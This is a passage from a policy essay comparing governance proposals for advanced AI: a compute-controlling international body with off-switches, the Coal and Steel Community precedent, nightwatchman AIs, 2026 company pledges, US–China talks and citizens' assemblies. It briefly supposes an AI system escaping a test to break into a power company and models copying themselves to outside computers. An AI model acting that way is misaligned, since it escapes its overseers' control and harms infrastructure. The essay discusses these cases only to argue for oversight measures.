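Two of Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, want to reduce the fear that drives states to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict through resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. Protecting data centres might discourage an attack by making it less likely to work, or provoke one before the protection is in place.

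### Adding a body that controls the computers

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy tries to give MAIM better information and less violent penalties. Its central institution would be the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Member states would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, starting with existing large data centres. AI research that used more than a threshold amount of computing power could take place only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms became more efficient.

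The IOCCR would develop safe AI and defences against its misuse, and let states use that AI for approved purposes. Staff would monitor every interaction between the AI systems and the outside world. Quotas for computing power would take account of each country's population and needs, so they would not simply preserve the current leaders' share.

| Function | MAIM alone | MAIM with the IOCCR |
|---|---|---|
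| Setting the limit | Each state decides what it will not tolerate | The IOCCR, though a large minority of members can impose a pause |
| Checking | Intelligence services | IOCCR staff at shared sites, and states' own monitoring |
| Judging | Each state judges its rivals | Members vote on penalties, but a state may also act on its own judgement |
| Punishing | Each state that has the means | The IOCCR cuts off access, members use off-switches, or a state attacks |
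| Changing or ending the rule | Each state can revise its threats | The IOCCR gradually returns control of computers to members |
| Calling the enforcer to account | No common procedure | Members appoint the leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament can dismiss the executive |

The IOCCR's penalties would rise with the seriousness of a breach. It could cut a state off from the most advanced models, then from all advanced models, and eventually from general computing power, and each step would require broader support. Members could also use remote switches to turn off computers if around 30% of them voted to do so. In an extreme case, a state with the necessary weapons could attack a site without anyone's permission. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

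The IOCCR could thus stop a state, and states could stop the IOCCR if one of its members captured it. This would guard against concentrated authority because no single body would have a monopoly on enforcement.

### The Coal and Steel Community's rule

The IOCCR's executive would be modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created by treaty in 1951. Coal and steel were essential to making weapons, and the founders hoped that managing them jointly would make another war between France and Germany impossible. Its institutions began work in the summer of 1952, a little over two years after the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the community.

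Nine officials, called the High Authority, ran the Community. They decided by majority vote, could not take instructions from any government, and could fine companies directly. For some of the most important measures, they needed the assent of a Council of Ministers from the six governments. Assent normally required four of the six votes, including at least one from a country that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. After a tied vote, a proposal could still pass if two such countries supported it and the High Authority insisted on it. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote, and companies and governments could challenge its decisions in court.

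The Council did check the High Authority's power. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the Council refused. A refusal could be just as important for AI, but it might also leave a dangerous project running. The IOCCR's designers therefore let a minority of members impose a pause that the executive opposes.

The plan would keep the Community's parliamentary power of dismissal but describes no court. A parliament would also be a weaker check in an organisation that included China and Russia than it was among six democracies. If national legislatures chose its members, as they did for the Community's assembly, some would come from legislatures that almost never oppose their own governments.

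The Community's history also gives little reason to hope that the IOCCR will shrink into a monitoring agency once states trust one another. In 1967 the High Authority merged into the European Commission, which had much wider responsibilities. The coal and steel treaty did end in 2002, because its founders had limited it to fifty years, but the IOCCR plan includes no end date.

### Six members out of twenty

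The 30% rule makes it difficult to protect a dangerous project. If the IOCCR had twenty members, any six could switch the project off, so at least fifteen would have to refuse to act for it to continue. But any six could also shut down a safe project to win a trade dispute. Raising the threshold to eleven would make this abuse harder, but ten members could then protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. With twenty members, the number needed to shut a project down and the number needed to protect it always add up to 21, so raising one lowers the other.

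Gathering the computers in a few places makes abuse more harmful. Once hospitals and power grids depended on AI running at the shared sites, a long shutdown could hurt many countries. Members that used little AI would lose least from a shutdown, and could threaten to vote for one unless other members made concessions.

A time limit would help. For instance, six members could be allowed to stop a site for two weeks, but extending the stop, or stopping the site again on the same grounds, would need a majority. That would give time to investigate without letting a small group destroy the agreement. This works only if the switch does no lasting damage and the host country cannot disconnect it.

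An attack has no such remedy, and a state that mistakenly destroyed a shared site would also destroy computers that every other member relied on. The right to attack is meant to protect against a captured IOCCR, but a captured IOCCR might defend itself with the best AI in the world. The plan's guess is that a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years after developing AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. Even if that is right, states' ability to overpower the IOCCR would be a temporary safeguard.

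### States that cannot intervene

Every member could vote to use the off-switches, so the plan gives smaller countries more influence than MAIM alone would. Six small states could together stop a superpower's project if the switch worked on the superpower's territory. But only a few countries could attack a distant, defended data centre. Brazil would need allies to stop a project that frightened it, while France might act alone. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons would have a privilege, and some of the others might conclude that they needed such weapons too.

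The plan relies on this inequality even before the IOCCR exists. It recommends that France and Britain strengthen their nuclear forces, and that European states warn that some kinds of AI development could lead them to intervene. The warnings should be deliberately ambiguous and come with an offer of cooperation. The author calls this pressure towards an outcome that benefits everyone, but is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

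A country that joined under threat of attack would not have given the free consent that Buchanan and Keohane consider necessary for legitimate rule. It might also comply only while the threat lasted. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty also faced pressure to join, but they risked losing trade rather than being attacked.

### Citizens and their own governments

Under the plan, the IOCCR would help protect citizens by slowing the race. Governments have often treated people well partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service. Oil-rich states that need little from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them, and AI that can replace workers and soldiers could have the same effect elsewhere. A race adds to the danger because a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that hands more decisions to machines. A slower race would give governments less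 reason to hand over those decisions.

A ruler facing no foreign threat might still want an army that never disobeys. The IOCCR could block this "singular loyalty", which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in their report on AI-enabled coups, by refusing to let members use its AI for it. But the members would decide which uses to approve, and many governments might prefer not to question what the others did at home. Citizens could not use the off-switches against their own government, because the switches only let governments act against one another.

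The monitoring could make matters worse, because if member states could inspect the records of how people used the shared AI, a government might learn which of its citizens had asked for help organising a protest. Inspectors might need to know that someone was designing a weapon, but they would not need to give every government other users' names. Citizens would need limits on access to these records and an independent court to enforce them, and a balance of power between states would not by itself provide either.

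### A nightwatchman that nobody could overrule

At the opposite extreme from mutual checks, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI on each spacecraft that settles another star system, to enforce a short code. The AI would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, causing astronomical suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property but does little else.

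Every colony would have its own enforcer because other galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a breach, and punishment would be useless if the breach had already destroyed them. An AI race poses a less extreme version of this problem, since states must penalize a defector before it wins. MAIM relies on states to respond in time, whereas a nightwatchman would always be present and strong enough to prevent the breach.

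No colony could resist its nightwatchman, which would monitor large factories and how people used their computers. A legitimate authority, such as a vote of all the colonies, could give it new rules, but Forethought leaves open how people would choose those rules. Making the rules hard to change could help prevent someone from capturing the whole system, but it could also block moral progress.

The number of designs also matters. If all nightwatchmen shared one design, and it had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 1% chance that all of them were flawed. With ten independent designs, it would be extremely unlikely that all were flawed, but the chance of at least one flawed design would rise to almost 10%. Variety would protect the colonies against oppression by all the nightwatchmen at once, but not against a disaster that a single failure could cause.

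A related essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a similar guardian for the period around the arrival of superintelligence. Its author says Forethought does not endorse it. Forethought thinks nobody should trust any current government with a nightwatchman's power, because technology that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

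## The pledges, talks and proposals of 2026

By late November 2026, most of the coordination that companies and governments had arranged that year consisted of requests, promises or talks, and no international body could stop a developer from training a dangerous model. These arrangements were at the opposite extreme from a nightwatchman that nobody could overrule, which is about the strongest enforcer anyone could design.

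| Arrangement | Functions it fills | Who can call it to account |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from people at AI companies (July) | None, since it asks governments to act | The signatories gained no power to answer for |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | Checking, against limits that each company sets for itself | Customers, investors and the public, if they learn what the evaluators find |
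| White House Accord (September) | Checking, by an auditor for each company | Mainly the US president, since no court can enforce it |
| Finnish-led call for an international institution (September) | None, since it asks others to help create one | Voters in the countries that support it |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | None so far, though warnings could help with checking | Each government answers only to its own institutions |
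| US–China understanding on military AI (November) | Setting a limit, in very general words | The other government, if it can detect a breach |

### What the companies promised

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is useful mainly as evidence that many of the people building advanced AI would welcome an outside limit. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. These employees can't slow their companies down themselves, except by refusing to work.

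On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Eunews opinion article *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) summarises the three steps he proposed. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with about as much access as an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on shared safety standards. Third, they would coordinate with China where possible. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Altman has since stressed that pacing does not mean stopping.

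Amodei also writes that developers in democratic countries cannot give up more than America's lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is seven months, the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese ones kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 14 months. If the American slowdown also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, as ChinaTalk's argument suggests it might, the lead would last 28 months. American companies could therefore slow down for a year or two without an agreement with China, but not for the decades that some safety researchers want.

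The evaluators could tell the public whether a company keeps its word, but Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a rival, because the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. An evaluator who found a dangerous model would have to rely on the company to stop using it, and the company could end the arrangement. Evaluators would be more independent if a common fund paid them, their contracts had fixed terms, and they could publish their conclusions without permission.

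On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and a company could adopt all three measures without slowing its AI development.

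AI companies' voluntary audits lack a regulator with the power to inspect the auditors and fine them. Congress created a board with those powers over financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. American companies had long had outside auditors, but Enron's had approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

### Whether rivals who slow down form a cartel

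Amodei's second step raises a legal problem that the first mostly avoids, because it could be treated as a cartel. In a cartel, competitors agree to restrict competition, usually by limiting output or fixing prices. If two AI companies agreed not to release a stronger model for six months, their customers would have to keep using the old ones, and both companies could keep charging for them.

The main American law against cartels, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have to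 make a similar claim to defend an agreement among themselves.

This strictness is reasonable because an agreement to develop technology slowly can make a product more dangerous. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce pollution. Each had feared that a competitor would install better devices first and force the others to spend money on them. The carmakers settled without a trial.

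European law leaves more room for agreements that benefit consumers. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in the EU to agree to stop producing the least efficient ones, partly because lower electricity bills would more than repay buyers for the higher price. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would partly resemble both cases, because it would raise safety standards while holding back a product that customers want.

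Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the agreement. Competition authorities offer this immunity to encourage members of a cartel to report one another. If AI companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, one of them could break the agreement to gain a lead, report its rivals and escape punishment, while the companies that had kept their word paid the fines.

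Companies can reduce this risk by avoiding secret bargains over release dates. Each can decide for itself to admit evaluators, though evaluators who passed one company's training plans to another could increase the risk. Companies can write safety standards together if newcomers may use them on equal terms. In the United States, they can also lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope the law will hurt their competitors. If a law then requires every developer to slow down, obeying it is not a conspiracy.

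An American president could also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Eunews reports that David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. But a company that slowed down alone would lose ground, and his statement doesn't protect companies that agree to slow down together.

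A slowdown could be legal and still not serve the public. Suppose three companies agree on a ceiling and a newcomer is about to exceed it. Stopping the newcomer might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect the three companies' profits, and it is hard to write a rule that does only the former. There would be less reason to suspect the companies of acting for profit if somebody else had chosen the ceiling and could make them lower their prices or share safe models.

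### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments are better placed than companies to agree on a slowdown, because competition law does not stop them from making treaties. The United States and China held the first of a new series of AI dialogues in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides.

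Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the dialogue covers AI's risks and benefits, and the two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House gave much the same account. He adds that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

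The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American AI system escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Without a warning, China might take the break-in for an attack by the US government. A call within an hour could explain what had happened and give engineers the information they need to stop the system. But the United States would have to admit losing control of its technology, perhaps while China was looking for weaknesses. China would also have to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

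The trade talks bring senior officials together regularly and let one side exchange a safety commitment for something else it wants, such as lower tariffs. But a dispute over tariffs could halt the AI talks. And neither a treasury secretary nor a vice-premier for the economy commands the soldiers and intelligence officers who would have to accept inspections.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in charge. He did not commit to slowing down. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

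Exchanging methods would still help a later agreement. If both countries measured a model's ability to write malicious software in the same way, they could state a limit that meant the same thing in both. In an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared list of such duties would be the first limit on developers from the talks, even if each government enforced it only at home.

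Both governments have objected to going further. Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings as exaggerated. The broadcaster VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei by warning that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Eunews, the ministry was responding partly to his call for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. To Beijing, Amodei was asking China to coordinate with American companies while their government kept China behind. Soviet officials had made a similar complaint in 1946. The objection does not rule out a slowdown on equal terms, but the United States would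 have to offer something on chips, and Amodei thinks a slowdown would be safe because of the lead that chip controls protect.

The US Commerce Department has tightened American restrictions with new rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. UDN reports that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times.

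### Human control of military decisions

The only limit on AI that the two presidents reportedly agreed to concerns its military use. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026) and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

Chinese accounts are less specific. According to Rediff, Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement mentions no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had publicly agreed that people should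 keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions than that agreement, but a breach would be harder to prove.

Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Even a rule requiring confirmation of every strike might mean little, because an officer who approved a thousand targets in an hour would spend an average of 3.6 seconds on each. An observer in another country could not tell whether the officer had examined the evidence or only pressed a button. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

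Each government has some reason to keep this understanding even if nobody monitors it, because neither wants its own software to start a war by mistake. But an army that leaves more decisions to machines can act faster. Kitsch Liao, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army has sought this advantage, and that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody has specified which decisions people must make. The understanding also leaves both countries free to train any model they like.

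### What middle powers could demand

Other countries do not have to wait for these two. In September, a group of states led by Finland called for an international institution for AI. As long as Trump rejects "globalist regulation", such an institution would probably have to begin without the United States, and its founders would need another way to influence American developers.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers, influential states that are not superpowers, let a developer sell AI in their markets only if its systems have passed safety tests. Like the ozone treaty's trade rules, this would make staying outside the arrangement costly. It would also give the participating countries four of the five functions, since together they could write the tests, choose the testers, judge the results and shut out a developer that failed. They could revise the rule whenever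 they agreed to.

An example with invented numbers shows when this could work. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it from the coalition's countries, and testing would cost it 4. It would rather pay for the tests than lose the 20. But the coalition's hospitals and companies may get benefits worth 60 from the AI they buy for 20, so a ban would cost them 40 a year, twice what it would cost the developer. The developer might therefore refuse to test, expecting the coalition not to impose the ban.

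The threat becomes much more credible if a second developer passes the tests. If the second developer's AI is almost as good, worth 55 for the same price, the coalition loses only 5 by excluding the first developer, which still loses 20, this time to a competitor. The coalition would be using competition to make developers safer, so it should try to win over one good developer before it threatens the rest.

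The EU already attaches conditions of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers that sell their most capable models there to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But companies sometimes prefer to wait. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU and Apple delayed its AI features there. Both blamed uncertainty about European rules, and neither suffered much visible harm from the delay.

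A larger problem is that restricting market access affects only what developers sell. A company could offer a tested model in Europe and Japan while using a much stronger, untested one internally to speed up research. The coalition could close this gap by requiring tests before internal use, but it would then need inspectors in California and Shenzhen. A company or government that expected a decisive strategic advantage would also care little about losing a fifth of its sales.

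Retaliation is likely too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules affect American technology companies. Twenty countries that adopted the same test together could resist such a threat better than one could. The coalition would be easier to hold to account than a council of two superpowers, because voters could replace its member governments, and developers could challenge a decision in court. People elsewhere would have no vote on the tests, but their governments could decline to use them.

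### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

All these arrangements leave the decision about how fast AI should advance to companies or governments. Landemore and Tang would give it to a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already suggested using one for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* later took up the idea.

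Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between countries, and call each a "stag hunt", which is another name for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. American companies use China's progress to argue against binding rules at home, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies. They conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

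If either government thinks it would gain more by winning alone, a credible witness won't change its mind. The assembly would then be useful only for its effect on public opinion.

#### Selection and independence

A lottery weighted by population would treat people more equally than any voting system proposed for AI so far. In an assembly of 100, India would have about 18 members on average, China 17 and the United States four. A country with five million people would usually have none. This may be why a superpower would refuse to be bound by the result. Forethought's treaty for a joint AGI project, by contrast, would give the United States 52% of the shares.

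A larger random assembly is also less likely to misrepresent public opinion by chance. Suppose 55% of the world's people would support a slower pace after hearing the evidence. An assembly of 100 would have about an 82% chance of producing a majority for it, and an assembly of 1,000 would have about a 99.9% chance. A larger assembly costs more and makes discussion harder, though members can talk in small groups.

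Nobody can bribe members or campaign for them before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. Once drawn, the 100 members are easy to find, and one who lives under an authoritarian government may fear punishment at home for voting against its wishes. Secret ballots, anonymity and deliberating abroad would help, but they would not protect a member's family if someone revealed the vote.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, gives a fuller plan, published in August, which depends more on the companies than the later essay's call for independence would suggest. She thinks there may be too little time to start with an assembly and proposes three stages:

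1. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft, with results broken down by region.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

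She has some evidence that the early stages are feasible. In 2022 Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. These projects show that companies can collect opinions on a large scale, but none involved asking a company to give up a lead over its competitors.

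The companies' models might also distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models check one another, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. She would therefore let people overrule the draft in the later stages and have the United Nations convene the final assembly, so that the companies do not control the process. But the UN answers to governments, and the assembly is supposed to be independent of governments as well as companies.

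#### Mandate and force

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that, before an emergency, members could set the bounds within which officials may act, and afterwards review whether the officials had acted legitimately. This would be more suitable work for an assembly, which could not approve every training run. For example, an assembly might decide in January that developers must stop training any model that copies itself to outside computers. If inspectors found one in June, officials could act within hours, and the assembly would later judge whether they had gone too far. Of the five functions, the assembly would help set the limit and would hold other bodies to account for the rest.

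Landemore says the global text would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and states could cite it, and breaking it would damage a government's reputation. She acknowledges that many signatories violate the Declaration every day. She also expects governments that refused to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips.

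The assembly would depend on others to impose those losses. It owns no chips, so chip-making countries would have to withhold them, and American companies design most of the advanced ones. The threat could influence a middle power but seems unlikely to sway the United States. In practice, the assembly would need a group of governments, such as the coalition LaForge and Orr have in mind, to promise in advance to apply its result in their own markets.

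National assemblies have had the most effect when a binding step followed. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. There is no worldwide referendum that could turn a global assembly's recommendation into law.

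A government can also use its spending to influence AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative people, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions" for AI systems from a pool of candidates, and the government would enforce their choice through its contracts. One country could start this without a world authority, though a developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore it.

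### The climate assembly of 2021

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers drew 100 places at random, weighted by population. Local groups found several candidates near each place, and a second draw selected one person per place so that the members together resembled the world's population in age, sex and education. The members met online for 68 hours in late 2021, with interpreters. They produced a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth, which the organisers presented at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

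UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the assembly, but Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) concedes that the declaration had no effect, and mentions a study published two years later that set out the assembly's problems. The article blames the politicians who ignored the declaration. That is fair, but civil society groups had organised the assembly on their own initiative, and the governments at Glasgow had never promised to do anything with the result.

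The assembly shows that a worldwide lottery is possible and that people chosen this way can agree on a text. An AI assembly would face the harder task of choosing between conflicting goals, such as earlier medical advances and a lower risk of disaster. It would also need a stronger commitment from governments than its predecessor had. A group of states could promise beforehand to accept each recommendation or publish their reasons for refusing within 60 days. They could still refuse, but citizens could demand an explanation and judge it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, could press for such a promise at the UN's new AI talks, which were first held in Geneva in July. According to Internazionale, nobody there proposed a moratorium on research.

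### Does anyone know enough, or have enough trust?

A sceptic can object that no world body, whether an assembly or a council of experts, could set the pace of AI well. To choose a safe pace, it would have to know how dangerous the next model will be, and developers themselves often find out only by building it. It would also have to know how a delay would harm a clinic in Kenya or a factory in Vietnam, which no central office knows. Its decision might be out of date before members finished discussing it. Americans and Chinese might also reject even a correct decision from a body they did not control.

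Part of the reply is that scientists can estimate a risk while an assembly decides how much risk is worth taking. In July a UN panel of 40 researchers, established by all 193 member states, published its first assessment of AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, hopes the panel will give governments a shared basis for action and compares it with the UN agency that has set common rules for aviation since the 1940s. The panel is in a weaker position than this comparison suggests, because aviation regulators can study the wreckage and flight recorder after a crash, whereas much of the important evidence about AI is inside companies that have reasons to keep it secret. The panel would learn far more if the embedded evaluators could report to it.

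Rules decided in advance, such as the one about models that copy themselves, solve the problem of speed for dangers that somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen dangers, officials would need temporary powers, and the later review would be the main protection against abuse.

The worry about local knowledge is harder to answer. Members from many countries would bring some of it, but they could learn little about the needs of thousands of clinics from the needs of one. They would do better to restrict only a few dangerous capabilities and leave harmless uses alone, because they would need to know much less about what everyone else wants.

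Trust in an assembly depends partly on who informs it. Members chosen by lot have no election to win, but whoever writes their briefings can steer the result. In the American proposal, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so companies would help educate the people who choose the rules for those companies. Critics and supporters of a slowdown could instead each nominate experts for members to question. China might still distrust a process that Taiwan's cyber ambassador helped design, and many Americans would distrust one run by the United Nations.

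The superpowers may not need to trust such a body much if it only makes recommendations, since they can reject bad ones. They would need to trust it far more before letting it decide when a training run must stop. If the assembly met several times before anyone gave it that power, they would have a record to examine.
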